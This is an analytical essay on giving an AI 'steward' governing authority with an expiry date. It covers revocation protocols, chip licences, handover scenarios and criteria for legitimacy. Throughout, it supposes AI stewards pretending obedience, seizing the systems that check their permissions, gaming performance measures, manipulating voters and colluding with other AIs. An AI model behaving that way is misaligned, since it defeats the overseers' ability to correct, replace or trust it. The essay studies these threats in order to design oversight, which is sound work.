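An expired permission does not stop work that an agent has already passed on. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a case in which an operator appears to shut down a task properly. The task confirms the cancellation, the operator revokes its credentials, and the program exits. But the task had already placed a message in another company's queue and reserved something with a supplier. The company can still act on the message and turn the reservation into a purchase.

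Shutting down everything the task had ever used would be a mistake too. The other company's agent may also be working for a second client, whose authorization is still valid. Zhu and Wang's procedure therefore follows the particular authority that has ended:

1. The operator records that the authority has ended, and nobody can issue new permissions under it.
2. Each company or service that could still act on the old authority starts refusing to do so.
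3. Each reports what it accepted before that point, and the operator matches the messages that some sent against the messages that others received.
4. Work that also has a separate valid authorization continues under that one alone.

There are three possible results: the authority has no effect left, it still has some, or nobody can tell. If a service does not answer, the result counts as unknown, never as a success. In a small set of tests, cancelling the task failed to prevent a late action in both attempts, and recording the end of the authority without step 2 also failed. With both steps, the system blocked the late action. The guarantee covers only services that have joined the scheme and can report what they are doing.

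*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls for tests in which somebody revokes an agent's permission during a long-running action. *AgentCap* (2026) checks every link in a chain of agents for revocation each time, without relying on earlier checks. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* accepts that revocation may be slow to reach a disconnected agent, so it recommends short-lived permissions and live checks for the riskiest powers.

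A steward would leave far more unfinished work than a software task does. After ten years, thousands of companies would be acting on its orders, some of which a ministry or court had separately approved. Those orders should continue under the authority of that ministry or court, but a country could identify them only if every order included a record of who else had approved it. Unless parliament decided in advance which orders would stay valid, as Congress did for Section 702, officials would have to sort through the unfinished work during the handback.

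### Licences, chips and the limits of a timer

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a certificate that an AI system would need to operate in a particular place for a particular purpose. It would have both an expiry date and a revocation status, which hospitals, insurers and regulators could check for themselves. Combining the two is sensible, because a certificate could be revoked after an accident without waiting for the expiry date, and would still lapse on that date if nobody revoked it. The scheme is still only a proposal, and it depends on hospitals refusing to use an AI system without a certificate, which is hard if they have come to rely on it.

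Other researchers would build the time limit into the hardware. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), James Petrie described AI chips that stop working unless they hold a current licence from a regulator. This is called offline licensing, because a chip could verify the licence's digital signature without an internet connection. Petrie thought a software update could add it to some existing chips within a year, though building it into new hardware would be more secure.

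By the end of 2025, no government required such licences and no major chipmaker had announced them. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress that May, would have chips verify their location but would not require expiring licences. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, argued in August 2025 that its chips should have no kill switches because hackers or hostile states could exploit them. Nvidia already licenses some of its software in a similar way. Computers that share one of its chips among several users borrow a licence from a server for a limited time, and the chip runs more slowly if they cannot renew it.

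Unlike a legal expiry date, a chip licence would stop an expired steward from issuing instructions that officials might keep following out of habit. But it would also switch off the steward when officials most needed to ask it questions, and anyone who could withhold a licence could shut down much of the government. A country could divide that power, for example by requiring signatures from any three of five independent bodies, so that two hostile bodies could not block a renewal. The licence could also allow a reduced level of computing for a few months after the mandate ended, enough to answer questions but not to run the economy.

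All of these timers control access, so they can end a steward's ability to move money, send orders or use a data centre, provided that something outside its control checks the date. Gray and Cheriton's guarantee holds when computers crash or messages disappear, but it does not cover parts of the system that behave arbitrarily, including a faulty clock. A steward that ran the office that issues its permissions, or maintained the machines that check them, could keep its access after the mandate ended, even if the term were shorter. To prevent this, people would have to keep the clock, the signing keys and the checking machines out of the steward's mandate from the start, and pay staff who understand them.

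A timer also cannot undo what a steward has already done. If the steward closed the last coal-fired power station in its ninth year, or signed a 30-year contract for water, the effects would outlast its authority. Parliament could limit this by requiring its approval for any decision in the final two years that would be expensive to reverse, or by delaying the effect of such decisions until after the renewal vote.

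## Proposals for an AI steward whose authority expires

Few people have written about how a governing AI's authority should end, and they hardly discuss what should happen if a renewal vote never takes place. Their proposals range from a paragraph in a comment thread to a draft charter with technical appendices.

### Three designs for temporary rule by an AI

On LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, a commenter who had worried about AI for years described asking Claude Sonnet 3.6, an older Anthropic model, whether a more powerful successor might serve as a guardian. The guardian would form one branch of a new world government, with a term of office and a sunset clause that ended the arrangement on a set date. People could then reconsider it, elect a different model or do without one.

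Claude answered that it would be extremely hesitant, would see itself as temporary and would work to make itself unnecessary. The commenter admitted that Claude gave these answers when pressed, and the answers are very weak evidence of how a future model would behave. The comment doesn't specify a term length, a threshold or a plan for what happens after the term ends. Its most useful idea is to let voters choose between models, so that they could reject one steward without rejecting stewards altogether.

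In the same discussion, participants doubted that an AI that keeps learning would stay trustworthy for long, and saw an advantage in a static one. If a model never changes, ten years of good government are better evidence about the next ten, because the same system would be governing. But freezing a deceptive model would not make it honest, and a frozen model would fall behind the newer systems available to a hostile state.

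In "Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?" (2012), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an AI somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. It would stop people from building more dangerous technology until they understood it better. Goertzel wanted it to have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, quickly raising its intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority would oppose if they knew of it in advance. It would also have to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

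The AI Nanny is temporary only in a limited sense, because no vote decides whether it stays and its power passes to another AI instead of returning to people. The time limit is one of the goals its builders give it, so the limit works only if they get those goals right. If they could do that reliably, they would have much less need for a time limit.

In 2026, Lucas Assis, an independent researcher in Brazil, published a far more detailed design that applies only to emergencies. Either a person or an AI may hold the emergency authority.

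1. Officials test candidates in simulated crises, and a body of human representatives approves them without knowing who they are. The sealed list has 7 to 20 names, including at least one AI if any AI has legal standing under the charter.
2. In an emergency, two thirds of that body and two thirds of a separate tribunal must vote to activate the procedure. Everyone who votes yes immediately gives up their institutional roles until the outcome is known.
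3. The system picks one candidate at random and issues a cryptographic key that gives the candidate operational authority for 72 hours.
4. The holder of the key cannot extend it, change the charter or issue orders that outlast it. A permanent public record stores every command as the holder gives it.
5. After 72 hours the key stops working and any unconfirmed command is void. The holder must appear before the tribunal within a day.

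Assis modelled this on the dictatorship of the Roman Republic, and argues that strict limits made the office safe regardless of the holder's character. Yet by Assis's account, the office became dangerous when Roman customs decayed and Sulla and Caesar held it without those limits. Caesar became dictator for ten years in 46 BC, and for life two years later. A time limit works only while the people who can change it choose not to, so although the key cannot renew itself, a frightened assembly could issue another when it expires, unless the charter also forbade that.

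The penalty for voting yes would discourage casual use. If a country applied the same penalty to votes on renewing a steward, legislators would have to give up their posts to keep even a good steward, and many would refuse.

Assis adds that reversing a decision must never be harder than carrying it out, and that the system must block any action without a prepared way to reverse it. This would limit what a steward leaves behind more than an expiry date would. But the rule would stop forestry, because felling a forest is easy and restoring one takes a century. It would also stop missile defence, because nobody can reverse the shooting down of a missile. Somebody would have to write exceptions, and a steward would be very good at arguing that its decisions fell under them.

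Assis acknowledges that nobody has yet set the threshold for what counts as an emergency, and that the groups best able to build the system would dislike a clause limiting their power in it. The 72-hour limit is easy to defend because an ordinary government would still be at work when the time ran out. If a steward had replaced the ordinary government, there would be no such government in place when its authority expired.

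### AI 2040 and the passing of the torch

Teslo considers the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the most concrete account of handover yet. The scenario is mainly a recommendation. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development, and AI companies have to make all their research public. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, and people hand over control to the AIs that year.

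Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, describe a cautious decade before superintelligence that includes "keeping the whole thing reversible". The pause can last indefinitely if nobody learns how to make AI reliably pursue what people want, so people stay in charge by default until the handover. The handover looks much more final. Mowshowitz writes of the handover in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that "hopefully we got it right on the first try".

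Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who worked on the plan as a paid critic, finds the last steps too abrupt. In the scenario, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AIs in 2039, and the handoff to AIs comes a year later. Ngo argues that most people could not understand and consent to this so quickly, even if experts were confident, and that the citizens of each country should decide how much influence AI has there. He wanted the dates removed, since the pace should depend on how research goes and how people vote. Mowshowitz would also prefer a slower handoff and reports that the authors would too, so the disagreement is mostly about what is achievable.

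An expiry date would meet part of Ngo's objection, because people who are unsure about handing over power forever might agree to five years. Williams writes that handover is extremely unpopular with the general public, and a short trial may be the only form voters would accept. But an expiry date does little to address the concern of Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks people working with AIs on alignment are likely to settle on wrong answers. If he is right, voters would be appointing a steward with undiscovered flaws, and an expiry date would protect them only if the steward left when its term ended.

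Competition would make it harder to end a steward's mandate. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that avoiding deference to AIs becomes less competitive as they improve, and that controlling them eventually becomes infeasible. The same pressure would return at every renewal. If two rival countries each had a steward and one let its mandate lapse, that country's officials would be making decisions at human speed while the other country's steward made them faster. To avoid this, voters might renew a steward they wanted to remove. The two countries could agree to end both mandates on the same day, but each would need to verify that the other had done so.

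Redwood Research recommends deferring only to AIs slightly more capable than the minimum needed to automate safety research and strategy. For a mandate, that would mean appointing the least capable steward that could do the job, which would also be the easiest to supervise and replace.

The vote on renewal may also come too late. In *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), Kokotajlo points out that people can start trusting AIs with their future long before AIs visibly make the decisions. In one ending of *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the same group, the AIs are on a path to taking over from around September 2027 but still pretend to be obedient. Similarly, a steward with a ten-year mandate could become impossible to remove in its third year, and people could find out only when the mandate expired.

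Anthropic denies that it favours a handover. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, the company describes granting AIs irrevocable, high-stakes power as a much larger step than gradually widening what they may do on their own. It calls for extreme caution about such decisions and wants to avoid making them now wherever possible. A mandate with an expiry date avoids granting irrevocable power only if people could actually take the power back on that date.

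### Why an AI might hand power back

The essay that recounts Kokotajlo's distinction between trust-handoff and decision-handoff also gives four reasons why AIs might return power voluntarily.

- They conclude that the handover was a mistake by human standards, because too few people had agreed to it or because people had overestimated the danger that prompted it.
- They achieve a limited set of goals, such as ending a period of extreme risk, and hand back before the next phase begins.
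- They could go further only by becoming more capable or by acting in unfamiliar conditions, and they cannot make themselves trustworthy there.
- They discover that their values are wrong, but remain honest enough to act on the discovery.

The last of these requires an AI that is badly flawed but still reliable on the one point that matters, which is an unusual combination. The second is the most promising for a mandate, because parliament could write down the goals beforehand. But Bosnia's 5+2 list shows that a condition can stay unmet for a long time when somebody benefits from that, and a steward that judged its own progress could always find more to do.

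The essay predicts that AIs will be cautious at first. The speed of progress would frighten aligned AIs, and they might slow it down, perhaps within a few weeks. They would keep their aims modest and avoid pushing society into unfamiliar conditions. People would be busy explaining their own values and advising the AIs on subjects the AIs had not mastered, such as philosophy. The essay concludes that people should not dismantle their own decision-making institutions, because the AIs are reasonably likely to hand authority back.

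A reader replied that keeping the institutions would not be enough, because they can survive on paper while losing the ability to govern. The reader argued that officials who advise an AI and review its proposals no longer produce the options, choose between them under pressure or carry out the choice. Yet people learn to judge difficult work by doing comparable work, and the first decisions they hand over are the hardest ones, which taught them the most. Their reviews may sound competent for years after they can no longer do the work. In the reader's view, a successful steward makes this worse, because no failures reveal the loss and keeping capable people in reserve looks more wasteful every year.

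There is some evidence for this in medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that began using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one suspicious growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4 percent afterwards, although they had used AI for only a few months. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes may explain part of the drop.

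A 2014 study of airline pilots by Stephen Casner and colleagues suggests that different skills fade at different rates. Sixteen pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. Most could still handle the controls well, even if they rarely practised, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position, deciding what to do next and noticing a failed instrument. Pilots who had stayed mentally engaged while the automation was flying seemed to keep more of these abilities. So careful supervision may preserve more skill than the reader's reply allows, though officials would have to follow the steward's work closely and not merely approve it.

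Retirement would add to the loss. If officials work for 30 years and their ages are evenly spread, a third of those who governed before the handover will have retired by the end of a ten-year mandate. The rest will have made no major decisions for a decade. After 30 years, everyone who governed before the handover will have retired.

The reader thought it an open question how people could keep their competence. One answer is to make officials practice governing. A province could govern itself for a month each year, with the steward forbidden to help except to prevent deaths. The officials would probably do worse than the steward, and the exercise would leave some people poorer or sicker. Voters would have to accept that to be able to choose at the next renewal.

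### Six conditions for legitimate authority

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) asks the more basic question of whether people could oversee a superintelligent authority even if it meant well. Rost argues that theories of government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. The authority in Rost's test case is close to a steward whose mandate lapses by default, because it has a limited domain, people can suspend or dissolve it, and it needs "mandatory periodic reauthorization". Rost applied six conditions to existing institutions, where rulers and ruled differ only modestly in ability, and then to this authority.

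| Condition | Existing institution | Problem with a superintelligent authority | What a solution needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A secret risk-scoring program in American criminal sentencing | Citizens cannot follow its reasons | New political theory |
| Accountability | Central banks | Overseers cannot evaluate its answers | Technical progress |
| Corrigibility, or accepting correction and shutdown | Roman dictators | It could resist the limits on it | Technical progress, though this is disputed |
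| Non-domination | The European Commission | Its abilities alone let it interfere at will | New political theory |
| Subsidiarity, or deciding at the lowest level that can cope | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Its competence attracts ever more powers | Better institutions |
| Resilience | Financial regulation after 2008 | Everything depends on one system | Better institutions |

Rost classes four of the six failures, those of legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience, as structural, meaning they would persist however well people built the system. Advances in understanding and controlling AI might fix the other two present failures, those of accountability and corrigibility.

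For legitimacy, Rost separates opacity from incomprehensibility. The company behind the sentencing program withheld its method as a trade secret, and the court could not make the company disclose it, but people could have understood the method if they had seen it. If a steward's reasoning includes steps that no human can follow, complete access to it would not help. The result depends most on this point. Some answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as a railway timetable in which no two trains need the same track, and people could accept those from a steward without following its reasoning. A decision on whether to raise interest rates is not easy to check in this way, and much of government resembles it.

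The conditions also stop being separate safeguards. A central bank may explain itself badly and still answer to legislators, who can replace its governor. But legislators must be able to judge an AI steward's work to assess its reasons, question its performance or contest its decisions. If they cannot, all three protections weaken together.

One objection is that Rost took the conditions from democratic theory, so a ruler beyond human understanding was bound to fail them. Rost replies that the framework gives varied results for existing institutions, which a rigged test would not do. That answers only part of the objection, because none of those institutions was defined as beyond human understanding. The classification is still useful because it separates failures a drafter can work on from those a drafter cannot.

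The case already included periodic reauthorization, and the four structural failures remained. A renewal vote cannot give voters judgement they lack, but it could help limit the growth of the system's powers. Rost expects those powers to grow in three ways: legislators give the system more work because it does well, crises push it beyond its mandate, or its duties turn out to have no clear boundary. If every added power expired with the mandate and needed its own renewal, legislators would have to reconsider each one they had granted.

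Rost also requires that overriding the authority not take more ability than the overriding body has. This is a good argument for default lapse. To revoke a steward's mandate, people have to organize a campaign against an opponent that can plan better than they can. Under default lapse, they can end its legal authority by doing nothing, though they would still need the means to enforce the lapse.

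### What administrative law suggests

Legislatures already give power to agencies that know more than they do. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) draws lessons from American administrative law, which governs such agencies. Caputo considers smaller tasks than a steward's, such as letting an AI propose the level of risk at which a company must test a new model, with an accountable person making the final decision.

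Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow and must be explicit when it delegates a major question. Caputo suggests that people might keep some matters, including the military use of autonomous AI, entirely to themselves, or let AI work on them only under close human direction. By the same reasoning, a steward should hold no power that a legislature did not clearly grant, which counts against letting its mandate continue when the legislature is silent.

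In 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that judges should no longer defer to agencies' readings of the laws that give those agencies power. An equivalent rule for a steward would bar it from ever interpreting its own mandate, including deciding whether the mandate has expired.

Judges often cannot tell whether an agency's technical decision was right, so they check how the agency reached it. They ask whether it considered all the evidence and gave its actual reasons at the time, rather than excuses it thought of later. Agencies must also publish many of their proposed rules and respond to public comments. A steward could do all this very quickly, and Caputo hopes that tools for inspecting an AI's internal workings might reveal its reasons more fully than anyone can learn a human official's. Without such tools, a superintelligent AI could satisfy the procedure more easily than an agency can,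 because it could produce a flawless record for whatever it had already decided to do.

A defender of default continuation could also point out that most American federal agencies have no expiry date, and that courts, annual budgets and new appointments keep them in check. But those checks work because judges and legislators can understand enough of what agencies do, and according to Rost, people would lose that understanding under a steward.

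### When voters cannot judge the record

Voters can see whether a mayor has had the rubbish collected, but they may be unable to tell whether a steward's economic policy was the best available, because nobody can observe how the country would have fared under another. Rost warns that a steward could also shape the measures people use to judge it. If parliament judged it on hospital waiting times, the steward might improve the hospitals or change when a wait starts to count. Perhaps only the steward would know whether the new figure still measured what patients cared about.

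This favours letting the steward's authority lapse by default. The steward's side has the information, and silence from people who cannot judge its performance does not show approval. A steward that never faces a vote may stay forever, whereas even votes unrelated to its performance would limit its time in office.

A defender of continuation would reply that such a vote is a lottery, which would remove good stewards as often as bad ones, perhaps because of a drought, and that the steward should stay until a court or an auditor finds a particular failure. This is a good argument against holding votes often. But a court that could not judge the steward would not find the failure either, and people would then be relying on a safeguard that never took effect. If a vote can only remove stewards at random, a fixed limit on the number of terms would remove them more predictably.

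Rost suggests that such an authority should work only where people can assess its results, which would benefit both sides. Electricity supply qualifies because everybody notices a blackout. Monetary policy is much harder to assess, and the error-cost formula can help estimate how much more support a renewal should need when voters can barely judge the results.

### When the steward shapes the alternative

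A prime minister facing an election can make promises and choose the date. An AI steward might also control how well its human replacements are trained, which facts reach voters and how the argument is presented to each voter.

On balance this also favours lapse, because the steward would have to win a public vote by a known date to keep its authority, when journalists and opponents are paying attention. Under default continuation it would need only to stop a campaign against it from forming, which nobody would notice.

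Defenders of continuation would answer that a known expiry date gives a manipulative steward an opportunity. Nicholas Biddle cut the Second Bank's lending because its charter was about to run out. A steward with an open-ended mandate has no deadline around which to time a crisis, and no reason to leave people unprepared in time for a vote. This reply is strong as long as the steward controls the preparations for a handback. But an independent office with its own budget could train the replacements and publish its own estimate of how the handback would go, which would make the expiry date much less of an opportunity.

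Limiting the steward's influence on the debate is harder. The essay on handoff describes hypothetical AIs that report how much opportunity they have had to manipulate a reader. In its example, an AI chooses an essay for somebody from a fixed menu of ten million, which amounts to about 23 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to single out one item. By this measure, a steward that could only pick one of two published statements would have one bit, while a steward that wrote a personal letter to each voter would have almost unlimited room to find persuasive words. Parliament could forbid such letters in the last year of a term. Bit counts do not reflect how persuasive the items on the menu are, however, so somebody other than the steward would have to write them.

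### When a gap opens within seconds

When a parliament fails to form a government, ministries usually carry on for months. Some of a steward's work could not wait that long. On 28 April 2025 Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity within seconds, and experienced engineers who were already on duty needed until the early hours of the next day to restore it. A country whose steward had run the grid for ten years might have few people who could do the same.

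The strongest argument for default continuation is that, without it, a missed vote would cause harm before anyone could hold another. The harm would affect people who had wanted the steward to stay as well as those who had not.

A defender of lapse would reply that the danger comes from people being unprepared to manage without the steward, and that continuing its authority hides this. A software fault or an attack could also stop the steward, leaving the same gap without a date to prepare for. A limited bridging device, such as a short holdover, can cover a missed vote. The argument from speed also applies only to work that fails quickly. Schools, courts and tax offices could wait a month for parliament to decide, so the danger of a blackout doesn't justify continuing a steward's authority over them.

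The reply succeeds for most government functions. For the grid and air defence, it depends on a working bridge and staff who have practised. Until a country has both, letting the AI's authority over these systems lapse when the mandate expires would be reckless.

### When one system does everything

A defeated American president leaves with a few thousand political appointees, while some two million civil servants stay. An AI steward might fill the roles of the president, the civil service, the statistics office and the auditors at once, so its departure would leave all of those roles empty.

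Suppose officials have a 90 percent chance of taking over any one function smoothly, and must take over ten on the same night. If the chances are independent, all ten will go smoothly only 35 percent of the time. This favours continuation when a single mandate covers everything, because a lapse would then be the largest and least rehearsed handback possible.

A defender of lapse would say that an authority with so much power should be the last to continue by default, and that its powers should be divided among several mandates. Ten mandates could expire in ten different years, so that officials took back at most one function at a time. On average one handback in ten would still go badly, but a country can cope with one failure far more easily than with several at once. Voters could also refuse to renew one power without giving up the rest.

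A steward that held ten offices under separate mandates would still be a single system. If it lied about the hospitals, people would have reason to distrust it everywhere, and when it gave up one office, it might use the other nine to make the handback fail. Rost therefore thinks any workable proposal would probably need several AI systems that check one another. They would have to come from different developers, since copies of one model could share the same flaw. Even then, they might learn to cooperate against the people they serve. If they didn't, voters could compare them, and a neighbouring system could take over a function for a few weeks while officials got ready.
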